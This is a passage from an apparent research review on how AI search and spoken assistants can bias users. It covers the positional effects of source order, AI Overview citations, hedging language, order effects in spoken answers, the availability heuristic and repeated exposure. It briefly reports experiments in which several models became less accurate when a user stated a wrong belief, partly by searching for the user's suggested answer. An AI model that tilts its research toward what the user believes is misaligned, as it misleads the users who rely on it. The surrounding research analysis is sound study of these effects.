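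*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) also reports that position has little effect on accuracy in realistic retrieval. Over 60% of queries returned at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten. A favoured position gives more influence to these distracting passages as well as to useful ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Arranging passages to suit a model's preferences worked no better than shuffling them at random.

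This is less reassuring for debated questions, because if order favours "yes" in one answer and "no" in another, the average is balanced but each reader still gets a slanted answer. There is some evidence that models weight political material by position. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that with politically slanted documents, Llama and Gemma relied more on the early ones and Mistral on both early and late ones, while Qwen weighted them more evenly. Llama and Gemma showed no such preference in the shuffling test, so the kind of material may matter as well as the model.

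### Which pages reach the model

A page can only influence the answer if the system retrieves it. Position can also matter at this stage, because some retrieval programs rank pages higher when the relevant passage is in a particular place, such as the opening lines. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes a test of four such programs on 11,987 questions, with the same model writing the answers each time. The quality of the answers varied with the position of the relevant passage in the page, in line with the retrieval program's bias. Training on passages from all parts of a page removed about four fifths of this sensitivity. If a program is biased towards opening lines, a page that leaves its best argument until the end might never reach the model.

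Google's AI Overviews draw on more than the links below them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. On average, 29.8% of the websites cited in an overview didn't appear on the first page of results. These sites scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites that did appear, so citing them isn't necessarily a bad sign.

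The sites cited in the overviews were more credible on average than the first page of results as a whole, largely because half of the links on that page led to social media and similar platforms. They scored slightly lower than the top three links alone (0.736 against 0.753 on a scale from 0 to 1). People mostly look at and open the top links, so the overviews offer them no real gain in credibility.

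*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to find a much smaller overlap. Only 18% of the pages that appeared in either an overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. But this study compared individual pages, while Haofei Xu and colleagues compared websites. By this measure, two lists of nine pages that share three also overlap by only 20%. Both studies show that someone who scrolls past an overview will often find different sources underneath.

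The selection is also unstable. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice at the same time, the two sets of pages overlapped by 66% for overviews and 78% for ordinary results. Small edits to the query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", altered the overviews' sources further. The more the sources changed, the more the text changed (a correlation of 0.62), but the text was compared by word overlap, which can't show whether an answer reversed its conclusion.

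A user's opinion can also change what the system finds. In another test, Xiao and Yu added a sentence to each question that gave the wrong answer as the user's belief and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models. The other three, all Claude models, showed no detectable drop. The two GPT-5.6 models lost accuracy mainly because they failed to find documents that contradicted the user, partly as a result of putting the suggested name in their search queries.

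### What the answer keeps from its sources

AI search systems can cite a page while using little of it. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Huang, Goyal and colleagues ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems, including ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. They split a sample of the answers into single facts and estimated how well each cited source supported them. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia's support was about 5 percentage points above the average for cited sources. Social media and forums were 22 points below the average, and sources with a negative tone were 14 points below.

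A list of citations can therefore look more varied than the text above it. But a forum thread may deserve less space than an encyclopedia article, and Huang and colleagues don't try to judge whether it does. They also found that the first source cited had slightly more support than average (3 points more in AI Overviews). This doesn't show a primacy effect in the model, because the order of the citations may differ from the order of the pages in its input.

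Most claims in AI Overviews match their sources. Haofei Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check them against the cited pages. The pages supported 89%. At least one page contradicted a further 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other about another 1.4%. In total, 4.1% of claims conflicted with a source, or about one claim for every two overviews.

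The 1.4% is especially relevant to debated questions because it covers cases where an overview states one version as fact although its sources disagree. For example, one overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, while another cited page gave 2023. But over half of the queries were about sport, and probably few of these claims concerned matters of opinion.

Another 7.0% of claims didn't appear in the text the researchers collected. Some of these may still have had support, because the researchers couldn't collect social media posts and often couldn't save weather pages before they changed. Human checkers agreed with the model's label for 98 of 100 claims, so labelling errors probably explain little of the total.

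Answers can also mislead by sounding too sure. Huang and colleagues found that words expressing doubt, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", made up 2.5% of the words in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in AI Overviews, falls of 40% and 60%. Words like "always" and "never" also became rarer, dropping from 1.0% to 0.7% and 0.5%. Huang and colleagues say that confident language survived, but it only fell by a smaller proportion than the words of doubt.

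Huang and colleagues compared the AI answers with those of a model working from memory, so these figures don't show that AI answers remove doubts expressed in their sources. Hedging is less warranted when a model has just found a page with the answer. Some of the 60% may also reflect a difference in style between two companies' models, since AI Overviews run on Google's Gemini.

Grossman and colleagues collected AI Overviews for debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. Of these overviews, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of replies from Gemini itself. Some of the overviews that opened this way presented the other side further down, but anyone who read only the first sentence would have missed it.

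### One question through both stages

Suppose a system retrieves eight equally good pages on whether obesity is a disease, four for "yes" and four for "no", and a "yes" page comes first. If the model gives the first page double weight, "yes" gets five-ninths of the answer, or 56%. If the answer then has nine sentences, five for "yes" and four for "no", and opens with a "yes" sentence, a reader who gives the first sentence double weight gives "yes" six-tenths of the total weight, or 60%.

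If a "no" page had come first, the same steps would have given "yes" only 40%, so two people could end up 20 points apart even though their answers came from the same eight pages. The two effects can also cancel out. If the last sentence is a "no" and the reader gives it double weight, the reader returns to 50%.

The double weights are invented, and real ones may be much smaller, but the example shows how an order effect in the model can become an exposure effect for the reader, who sees five sentences for one side and four for the other. This matters because the evidence for exposure effects in readers is stronger than that for order effects.

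No study has yet measured how the order of a model's sources affects readers' opinions. Ma did not test the summaries on readers, and those in Yiwei Xu's experiment were far more slanted than reordering sources is likely to make them, so multiplying the two results would give a meaningless number. Researchers could measure the effect by shuffling a model's sources, showing the resulting answers to different people and comparing their opinions afterwards. They would probably need thousands of participants, because the differences between Ma's summaries were small and showed up on only one of three scores.

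## Listening to an answer: whether the first or the last point weighs more

A spoken answer to "Is obesity a disease?" might give one reason for "yes" and then one for "no". The listener can't see both at once, so they have to remember the first while judging the second. Ji and colleagues suspect that the opening sentences will have the most influence, but much of the research on memory and surveys suggests the last ones will. No experiment on spoken search seems to have tested which is right.

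### The case for the first sentences

Ji and colleagues mention the idea that sighted listeners rely on the first few sentences, but only as an example in the introduction to a paper about research methods. They cite no experiment that tested it.

Ji and colleagues give some reasons to take the idea seriously. Listening takes effort, and sighted people are generally worse at it than people with visual impairments. Someone working hard to follow a voice has less attention left to question what they hear. They also describe a study by Jiang and colleagues in which listeners made a first judgement at the start of an utterance, which could affect their final decision. But those listeners were judging whether a voice sounded confident or doubtful, so the study provides little evidence about the order of arguments.

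None of this favours the first sentences in particular. A listener who can't keep up could just as easily lose the beginning and remember the end. Ji and colleagues also suggest that users might be more engaged and emotionally aroused at the end of a recording than in the middle.

### Measuring attention without a screen

Most of the paper is about how to study biases when there are no clicks to count and eye movements provide little information. One option is a laboratory experiment in which a hidden person plays the search system while participants wear sensors. An electroencephalogram (EEG) headset would record electrical activity in the brain, which researchers use to look for signs of attention, active thinking and working memory. A wristband would measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which tends to increase with arousal because people sweat more. The user's tone of voice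 might also reveal a bias, as when someone asks whether climate change is "REALLY" happening.

These signals are hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues cite two studies in which skin conductance rose when people encountered views they disagreed with. In a third, on team discussions, it rose when people encountered information that supported their own view.

In a pilot study, seven people listened to about a minute of search results on each of 12 topics. Ji and colleagues compared a topic that participants found easy (Antarctic exploration, rated 1.3 out of 5 for difficulty) with one they found harder (registering freight ships, rated 3.0). Brain activity increased after about 0.75 seconds on the harder topic and 1.75 seconds on the easy one. Skin conductance tended to rise during the harder topic and to fall or stay level during the easy one.

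With so few people and only two topics, other differences between the recordings could explain these results. The pilot was also about difficulty, not bias. Even a perfect sensor would show only which sentences people paid attention to, so researchers would still have to ask them which way their opinions had moved.

In a companion paper, *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search*, four of the same researchers propose a more direct test with a four-by-five design, 400 participants and four spoken passages. They don't seem to have published any results.

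### Why the last words may stay in memory

People who hear a list usually remember its last few items better than people who read it. Glenberg and Swanson found in 1986 that people remembered lists they heard more accurately than lists they saw, especially the last items. One explanation is that the sound of the last item lingers because nothing has followed it. In other experiments, a single extra spoken word at the end of the list removed much of the advantage, even when people knew they should ignore it. An assistant that ends a spoken answer with "Would you like to know more?" might therefore weaken the effect of its last point.

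These experiments differ quite a bit from listening to a real answer, since a list of words or digits contains no argument, and people can remember a point without believing it.

Some evidence suggests that both ends of a series get more attention than the middle. *Results Presentation Methods for a Spoken Conversational Search System* (Trippas, Spina and colleagues, 2015) describes an online experiment in which people judged summaries of search results as text and as audio. The first two summaries got the most attention for queries with one clear meaning, as in earlier research on screens, while the first and last did for broader queries. A debated question is probably more like a broad query, but the paper doesn't report this pattern separately for audio and text.

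People choosing between options they meet one at a time also tend to prefer early and late ones to those in the middle. In *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, Canic and Pachur (2014) used computer simulations to explore why. A sizeable primacy effect appeared only when the sequence was fairly short or the simulated choosers were very reluctant to abandon their current favourite. If arguments work in the same way, the middle is the weakest place in a long spoken answer. But a weak middle doesn't predict which point will weigh more in an answer with only two.

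### Options people read and options they hear

Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades because the order of answer options can change a poll's result. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, predicted that people would favour the first options when reading (primacy) and the last options when listening (recency). Readers start at the top, think most about the first options, and may stop when they find one that seems good enough. Listeners have little time to consider each option before the interviewer reads the next, so they can think most about the last one.

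Krosnick and Alwin tested only the prediction about reading. In the 1984 General Social Survey, interviewers showed American adults a card listing 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty and good manners, and asked them to choose the three most desirable. People chose a quality more often when it was near the top of the card.

Holbrook and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction about listening in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*. They analysed 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys, in which interviewers read out two options in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others. The effects they found were mostly recency effects and more common when the question was hard to understand.

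A telephone question with two options is fairly similar to a spoken answer with two sides, but survey options are positions given without reasons, and many people already know which they prefer. The card and telephone surveys also asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of hearing the options rather than reading them.

The best evidence that order matters more in speech than in writing comes from two consumer research studies in *Effects of Presentation Order and Communication Modality on Recall and Attitude* (Unnava, Burnkrant and Erevelles, 1994). In both, the order of the arguments affected how persuasive a message was when people heard it, but not when they read it.

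Their explanation, however, suggests a primacy effect. They found that listeners, unlike readers, used a "first-in-first-out" strategy, recalling earlier arguments before later ones. If people give more weight to what they recall first, the opening argument should benefit, as Ji and colleagues suspect.

The two bodies of research may not conflict. A telephone respondent answers just after hearing the last option, while it is still fresh. Someone who listens to a longer message and then thinks back over it may well start at the beginning. The commercial setting matters too. Messages about products usually argue for one side, and a second argument that adds to the first might have a different effect from one that contradicts it.

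### Updating a belief one point at a time

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 that predicts when each effect should occur. In their *belief-adjustment model*, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence. For judging whether a single claim is true, the rule is:

new belief = old belief + w × s

Belief runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and s is the strength of the evidence, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The weight w depends on how far the belief can still move. For evidence in favour, w = a × (1 − old belief), and for evidence against, w = a × old belief. The person's sensitivity to evidence, a, is between 0 and 1 and may differ for evidence in favour and evidence against.

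For example, a listener might be undecided about whether obesity is a disease (0.5) and have a sensitivity of 0.5 to both sides. The answer contains one point for (+0.6) and one equally strong point against (−0.6).

| Order | Start | After the first point | After the second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.455 |
| Against, then for | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.545 |

In the top row, the first point raises belief by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15. The second point, which is against, lowers it by 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6, or 0.195. The second has a larger effect because the same opposing evidence lowers belief more when current belief is higher. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe this as a central hypothesis of the model.

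The result is a recency effect of 0.09. If the listener treated the two points as independent evidence and weighed them consistently, the points would cancel out and belief would return to 0.5 in either order. Giving the last point more weight might still be reasonable if listeners assume that a speaker saves the better-supported conclusion for the end.

When both points are equally strong and the listener is equally sensitive to each, the gap between the two orders is always (a × strength)², whatever the starting belief. Halving the strength of both points would therefore cut the gap to about 0.02. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) sets out a version of the rule with no separate sensitivity, which is equivalent to setting a to 1. At the original strength, the listener would then end at 0.32 or 0.68, depending on the order. The model allows anything from a trivial effect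 to a huge one, and only data on real listeners could show which is realistic.

If both points favour the same side, the same arithmetic predicts the same final belief in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) also notes this prediction, which matters for auditors because they evaluate evidence piece by piece. So a spoken answer that argues for only one side should shift opinion through exposure, regardless of the order of its sentences.

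The model's prediction for mixed evidence has some experimental support. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects when pieces of evidence conflicted, and these effects were larger when the pieces were further apart in value. Recency persisted even after training meant to help people understand the task.

### When people judge only at the end

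The example assumes that the listener updates after each point. Hogarth and Einhorn also considered people who hear all the points first and then adjust their judgement once, from an initial view that the first point can set. For a few simple points, the model then predicts that the first will weigh more than the last.

Suppose the listener averages the two points but gives the first one double weight. When the point in favour comes first, the average is (0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6) / 3, or +0.2, and belief rises from 0.5 to 0.55. When the point against comes first, belief falls to 0.45. The double weight is an invented figure, but with it the same words produce nearly the reverse of the result in the table.

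Hogarth and Einhorn expected complex items to bring back recency, even when nobody asked for people's opinion until the end, because people would find the items too hard to hold in memory together and so would update as they went along. In long series, they expected a shift towards primacy as people became tired or less responsive to new evidence.

When a smart speaker reads out two short reasons, listeners might give more weight to the first (primacy), but if the reasons are complicated, they might give more weight to the last (recency). Follow-up questions could also lead to recency if users form an opinion after each reply before asking for the next.

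The model can be hard to refute because researchers often don't know which method people used. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, which applies the model to a game about inflating balloons, suggests that players might have evaluated each step, judged the whole series, or switched between the two. If listeners can do the same, the model could explain after the fact why either the first or the last point weighed more. It also doesn't make separate predictions for speech and text, so any difference between them has to come from how people process each one.

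### A podcast before or after a results page

The most recent experiment in this area is less relevant to the question than it sounds. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Junjie Wang and colleagues gave 483 Americans both a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic. About half got the podcast first. Participants rated their opinion on a seven-point scale at the start and after each format.

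Three of the six topics were only moderately controversial, including whether obesity is a disease. The other three were abortion, carrying guns without a permit, and admitting more refugees to the United States. The material supported the claim, opposed it or was balanced. Google's NotebookLM made the podcasts by turning sources into a conversation between a man and a woman. The results pages had ten links and an AI overview.

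Wang and colleagues report that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than those who saw the results page first (d = 0.10, a very small effect). Their analysis doesn't support this conclusion. The coefficient behind it, 0.38 points, is the difference in how favourable the two groups were to the claims before they had read or heard anything. The tests of whether the groups then changed differently found no significant difference.

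The raw outcomes were also almost identical. In the podcast-first group, 58.4% of people had changed their opinion by the end and 17.7% had switched sides, compared with 58.8% and 15.4% in the other group. The gap in switching could easily be due to chance.

The table regroups the results by the format people had just used and compares those who got one-sided material with those who got balanced material in the same order.

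| Format | Place in the sequence | Effect of supporting material | Effect of opposing material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | First | +0.64 | −0.44 |
| Podcast | Second | +0.17 | −0.51 |
| Results page | First | −0.16 | +0.35 |
| Results page | Second | −0.28 | −0.17 |

(Figures are points on the seven-point scale, and positive numbers are shifts towards supporting the claim. Only +0.64 and −0.51 were statistically significant.)

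All four podcast figures point towards the side the podcast favoured, while only one of the four results-page figures does. Podcasts may therefore have moved people whether they came first or second. This is only suggestive, because none of the eight comparisons would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

Even if the pattern is real, sound may not be the reason, because exposure alone could explain why the podcasts had more effect than the results pages. The podcasts were more one-sided, since Wang and colleagues told NotebookLM to focus on sources that took one side. Their slanted results pages still had five results for each side, because they used the same extreme ranking as the experiment by Draws and colleagues.

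Compared with opinions on abortion, guns and refugees, opinions on the moderately controversial topics started 0.80 points more favourable to the claim and moved 0.66 points further in the unfavourable direction in the first step. The 0.66 figure measures the direction of the change, not its size. Overall, 62.5% of people changed their opinion on the milder topics and 54.5% on the others. We would expect this difference if people hold firmer views on abortion than on obesity, but it could be due to chance. Participants' knowledge of AI, intellectual humility and enjoyment of hard thinking made no clear difference.

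The podcast experiment can't show whether listeners give more weight to the first point or the last. In each condition, the podcast and the results page favoured the same side or were both balanced, so swapping them changed which format came first but didn't put the opposing argument before the supporting one. The researchers also didn't rearrange the points within a podcast or give anyone a transcript to read. The simulated Alexa experiment can't answer the question either, because the answer for the opposing candidate, when there was one, always came second.

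### An experiment that could answer the question

A proper test would present two arguments in both orders, using the same words in speech and in writing. Researchers could write short "yes" and "no" arguments on a question such as whether obesity is a disease, and have other people check that they are about equally strong. One group would hear the "yes" argument first and another the "no" argument first. Two more groups would read the arguments in those two orders.

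Linking the arguments with "however" would make the second sound like a reply to the first, so it would be safer to introduce them with "One argument is" and "Another argument is". Participants would rate their opinion before and after hearing or reading the answer. The researchers would record the direction of each change as well as its size, since size alone can hide an effect. They would then compare the effect of order in speech and in text.

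Asking participants for their opinion after each argument might itself cause a recency effect, because it makes them update their opinion step by step. Most participants should therefore answer only at the end, as real users would. Some could wait ten minutes before answering, to show whether any advantage of the last point fades as the memory of its sound fades.

The experiment could add a fifth and sixth group, who would read the text one sentence at a time, at speaking speed, without being able to go back. Unnava and colleagues note that earlier research attributed differences between audio and print to how much control the audience has over the pace. If order mattered as much in these two groups as in speech, the effect would come from the lack of control over the pace, not from the voice.

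The main difficulty is sample size. Reliably detecting an order effect of d = 0.2 in speech alone would take nearly 800 participants. Detecting a difference of the same size between the order effects in speech and in text would take about 3,100 across the four main groups. The 400 participants planned in the companion proposal, split evenly into those groups, would likely be enough to detect this difference only if it were at least about 0.56 standard deviations.

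## The availability heuristic: what an answer makes easy to recall

An answer can also affect judgement through what people remember of it later, regardless of the order of its points. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug's side effects may forget the percentages within a week and remember only the example of a patient who went blind. If a friend then asks how risky the drug is, that patient comes to mind first and, according to the availability heuristic, makes the risk seem higher.

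### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, explored the heuristic in ten studies. They considered ease of recall a reasonable guide to frequency, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists a successful 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants (d = 0.50).

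The letter task is a little unfair, because Tversky and Kahneman chose its five letters from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first. Most consonants are more common in first place, so someone who assumed the same of these five would get every question wrong.

In another of their studies, which is closer to listening to a voice assistant, people heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. On the others, the sexes were reversed. People who tried to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 less famous ones. Another 99 people judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

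In *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, Lewandowsky and Smith (1983) tested the idea more directly by making the obscure names easier to remember. They showed 36 people lists with equal numbers of men and women, in which either only the men or only the women were famous. When the obscure names were not repeated, people recalled 6% of them and thought the list had more names of the famous sex. When each obscure name appeared five times, people recalled 41% of the obscure names and estimated that they made up 53% of the different names on the list.

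Lewandowsky and Smith had told participants to count each name only once. A few may have counted repeats anyway, but most can't have. The obscure names filled about 50 of the 60 places on that list, so counting every appearance would have given an estimate of around 83%.

### The number of examples or the ease of recalling them

These results might arise because people judge by how many examples they recall, or by how easy it feels to recall them. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990; journal version 1991) tried to separate these explanations in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked 40 students to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Most people find it easy to think of 6 and hard to think of 12. The students then rated their own assertiveness out of 10.

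Students who described 6 assertive acts rated their assertiveness at 6.3 on average, and those who described 12 rated it at 5.2. With unassertive acts, the averages were 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. More examples had less influence, apparently because students took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that the behaviour wasn't typical of them. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern.

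This finding now looks doubtful. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) repeated the original experiment with 661 people and found no evidence of an effect on assertiveness ratings. A meta-analysis by Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) had found that an effect remained after correcting for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish only positive results). *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on the Replication Index blog, argues that the correction was incomplete and that publication bias could explain all 200 significant results. *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm*, an earlier post on the same blog, notes that the first experiment had only about ten people per group.

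Schwarz and colleagues also measured how people saw themselves, not how common they thought something was. *The availability heuristic revisited* used frequency estimates, and reports that these were highest when people believed that something irrelevant had made recall harder. That fits the idea that ease of recall matters, but the experiment had only 28 students.

The dispute matters less for search, because the system supplies the examples and users don't have to think of twelve themselves. The results with name lists are more relevant. They suggest that a group seems larger when people remember more of its members, whether or not the feeling of ease contributes.

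### How an answer could influence what people remember

A composed answer often has room for only one or two examples, and the model chooses them. If a user asks about the risks of an operation, the model could describe a patient who died or one who went home the next day. Both cases may be real, but they give the user very different outcomes to remember.

Details can make a case more memorable. Lewandowsky and Smith cite a mock-jury experiment by Reyes, Thompson and Bower, in which people remembered vivid information better and gave it more weight in their verdicts. A model that describes the dead patient's age, job and last words could have a similar effect, even if it states the correct death rate in the same paragraph.

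The cases an answer leaves out also matter, because users can't recall cases they never saw. Uneventful recoveries are less likely to make the news, so a model's sources may include few of them. Azzopardi describes a study by White and Horvitz, who found that search engines returned a disproportionate number of results that exaggerated the seriousness of harmless conditions. This can lead people to overestimate their chance of having a serious illness. A model that uses the same pages could reproduce the imbalance in its answer.

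The same case might also come up repeatedly. Suppose someone asks about the operation on Monday, the recovery on Wednesday and the cost on Friday, and all three answers draw on the same news story. The user may later think there were several deaths. Tversky and Kahneman cite memory experiments in which repeated items seemed more frequent when the repetitions were spread out than when they were close together. If this also applies to searches, a case mentioned three times over a week could have more influence than one mentioned three times in a single answer.

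### Two accurate answers about violent deaths

Data on causes of death show how far two accurate answers could differ. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) re-examines a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues that compared how common causes of death were in the United States with how often newspapers reported them. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but newspapers reported it 9.6 times as often. Homicides therefore made up about 44% of deaths from the two causes but about 91% of the newspaper reports about them.

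Suppose two systems answer a question about violent deaths, and each describes ten real cases. One chooses cases in proportion to how often each kind of death occurs, and the other in proportion to how often newspapers cover it. A week later, the users have forgotten any statistics and judge how common each kind of death is by the cases they still remember.

| How the answer chooses and describes its cases | Homicides | Suicides | Homicides as a share of remembered cases |
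|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to deaths, all equally memorable | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| In proportion to deaths, homicides more memorable | 4 | 6 | 51% |
| In proportion to coverage, all equally memorable | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The middle row uses the recall rates from Tversky and Kahneman's study, which were 65% for famous names and 42% for less famous ones. At those rates, users would remember about 2.6 homicides and 2.5 suicides, so homicide would seem slightly more common even though the answer included more suicides. But the choice of cases has a much larger effect than how memorable they are, and every statement in all three answers could still be true.

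The calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that people have no other information. Pachur combined the 1978 American data with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much coverage to dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people's estimates were skewed in the same direction only in the American data. Overall, the results were about seven times more likely if people did not overestimate dramatic risks relative to undramatic ones than if they did.

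People's estimates were more closely related to the deaths they could recall among people they knew. Pachur suggests that people may discount examples from the media because they doubt these are representative. The three studies had only 204 participants in total, and Pachur compared how people ranked the risks, which can miss smaller errors. Even so, this is good evidence that memorable examples don't automatically distort estimates.

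It is unclear whether people would discount an assistant's examples in the same way. Pachur suggests that this correction may depend on whether people can tell where an example came from. If so, a spoken answer that doesn't name its sources might be harder to correct for than a newspaper story.

### Conflicting science on a results page

Azzopardi lists only five papers on availability in search. Two of them concern experiments by Alamir Novin and Eric Meyers on how students make sense of conflicting science. Novin and Meyers published the fullest account in 2017. Their earlier report, *Controversial Search Engine Results*, describes the method and preliminary results.

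Novin and Meyers chose the topic of biofuels because few people know it is controversial. Growing corn for fuel uses land that could produce food, which can raise food prices. In a pilot study, 14 participants read Google's own results, which didn't highlight this debate, and none mentioned it in their summaries.

In the main study, 60 participants read a mock page with six results. One result contradicted the others and appeared at the top, middle or bottom. Participants rated how useful each result was and summarised the topic for a colleague. This time 67% mentioned a controversy, and the figure reached 90% when Novin and Meyers took the order and type of document into account. They say order played a significant role, but the early report doesn't give separate figures for the three positions.

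The pilot result shows the effect of leaving something out, which is hardly surprising because people who know nothing about a debate can't describe it. The main study is less clearly about availability. Azzopardi reports that searchers found easier-to-read articles more useful, which the researchers attributed to availability. One participant said a detailed article on making fuel from algae was hard to follow without knowing more about biofuels.

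But a text that is easy to read isn't necessarily easy to recall. Weingarten and Hutchinson distinguish between *processing fluency*, the ease of taking in information, and the ease of retrieving it from memory. The algae article had a problem with processing fluency. Novin and Meyers also asked people to write summaries and rate usefulness, not to estimate how common anything was.

Other search experiments are just as hard to interpret. Azzopardi notes that when people see mostly correct answers and then answer correctly, either availability or exposure could be responsible. The pages they see give them more evidence for one side and also more to remember in its favour.

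### Three rounds of the same bias

The best evidence on repetition comes from three experiments that Epstein and colleagues published in 2025, with 1,488 American participants. The researchers found that seeing similarly biased content repeatedly shifts people's opinions more than seeing it once, which they call the *multiple exposure effect*. One was the three-search experiment with Clinton and Trump described earlier, another used a simulation of Twitter (now X), and the third used the simulated Alexa. After each of three rounds, participants said again which candidate they would vote for.

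| Platform and candidates | People in biased groups | VMP after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Net change per 100 people after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Clinton and Trump) | 176 | 14.3%, 20.2%, 22.6% | 7, 10, 11 |
| Twitter (Morrison and Shorten) | 322 | 49.7%, 61.8%, 69.1% | 25, 32, 35 |
| Alexa (Morrison and Shorten) | 318 | 72.1%, 91.2%, 98.6% | 33, 42, 46 |

(The net changes are worked back from the published percentages and test statistics.)

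In the Alexa experiment, the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate rose from 147 to 292 out of 318 (46% to 92%), a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 98.6%. This shift is very large, but these Americans knew almost nothing about the two Australian candidates, and they heard six answers in a row that supported the same one.

On all three platforms, the first round had the largest effect and the third added little. In the search experiment, the favoured candidate gained only two more supporters in the third round, which could easily be due to chance. The gains shrank with each round, although Epstein and colleagues call the effect additive. In the Alexa experiment, the gains shrank partly because few people were left to persuade.

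Epstein and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, so readers can't check which analyses they had planned. The search data are also old, dating from May 2016, while the other two experiments took place in early 2024.

### Why further rounds moved people further

Availability could explain these results. After six answers in favour of Morrison, a participant can recall more good things about him than about Shorten. But Epstein and colleagues didn't ask participants what they remembered, so they can't show that those who recalled more good things about a candidate shifted further towards him.

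Another possible explanation is the *truth effect*, the tendency to believe statements more after seeing them repeatedly. Epstein and colleagues cite research that found it even for false statements. But it doesn't fit these experiments well, because most of the content was new each time. Every tweet was different, and each Alexa round had a new list of questions. The search experiment repeated the most content, with 10 of the 30 results in the second round and 20 of the 30 in the third coming from earlier rounds. It also had the smallest gains, although this may be because people already knew Clinton and Trump. The truth effect may still have contributed a little, since the overall message that one candidate was better was repeated.

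The simplest explanation is that people learned more. Each Alexa round gave them two more reasons to prefer the same candidate. Someone who trusts the assistant and knows little else should be more confident after six reasons than after two, even without a memory bias.

Asking participants four times who they would vote for may also have affected their answers, since some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Control groups saw balanced material and answered the same questions equally often, and their preferences barely changed. This shows that repeated questions alone don't shift votes, but it doesn't rule out guessing, because balanced material gives people no hint about which answer the researchers expect. About a fifth of people in the biased Alexa groups reported noticing bias, so at least some could have guessed.

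A comparison with the group's earlier Alexa experiment doesn't settle this. In that experiment, six one-sided answers with questions only at the end produced a net change of about 34 people in 100, compared with 46 here. Repeated questioning might explain the difference, but the new experiment's answers may also have been more persuasive, since the net change had already reached 33 after two answers, before anyone had answered the questions a second time.

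New information probably explains most of the effect, but the other causes could each have contributed. To isolate availability, researchers would have to keep the information the same and change only how easy it is to remember, as Lewandowsky and Smith did with names.

### Asking people how common something is

The evidence for availability effects in conversational search is almost entirely indirect. The name lists didn't answer questions, Novin and Meyers used a page of results, and Epstein and colleagues used scripted answers and asked about candidates. The experiments on AI summaries measured attitudes and intentions, but the heuristic concerns how common or likely people think something is. A change in attitude doesn't show that this estimate has changed.

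A direct test could have participants ask an assistant about an operation. Every answer would state that 1 patient in 1,000 has a serious complication. One group would also get a vivid account of such a patient, and another a plain account with the same facts. Other groups could read about an uneventful recovery, or read about the patient with the complication in three answers instead of one. The next day, the researchers would ask, "Out of 1,000 people who have this operation, how many have a serious complication?"

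They would also ask participants to write down every case and figure they remembered. Availability predicts that people who got the vivid account would recall the patient more often and give higher estimates. If people who remembered the correct rate still gave higher estimates, the case would be overriding a figure they knew. If only those who had forgotten the rate did so, they would be using the case in place of the forgotten figure. This second comparison would be only suggestive, because the groups would differ in what they remembered as well as in what they read.

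Comparing three answers that mention the same patient with three that each mention a different one would help to separate the effect of repetition from that of new information, because three patients are slightly more evidence that complications happen than one patient mentioned three times. Researchers should also ask participants how many separate patients they read about, because some might mistake one patient for three.

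The researchers should also measure attitudes, separately from estimates of likelihood. A vivid account might make people less willing to have the operation by making the complication seem worse, even if they still put the chance of it at 1 in 1,000.

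## Chat search and echo chambers

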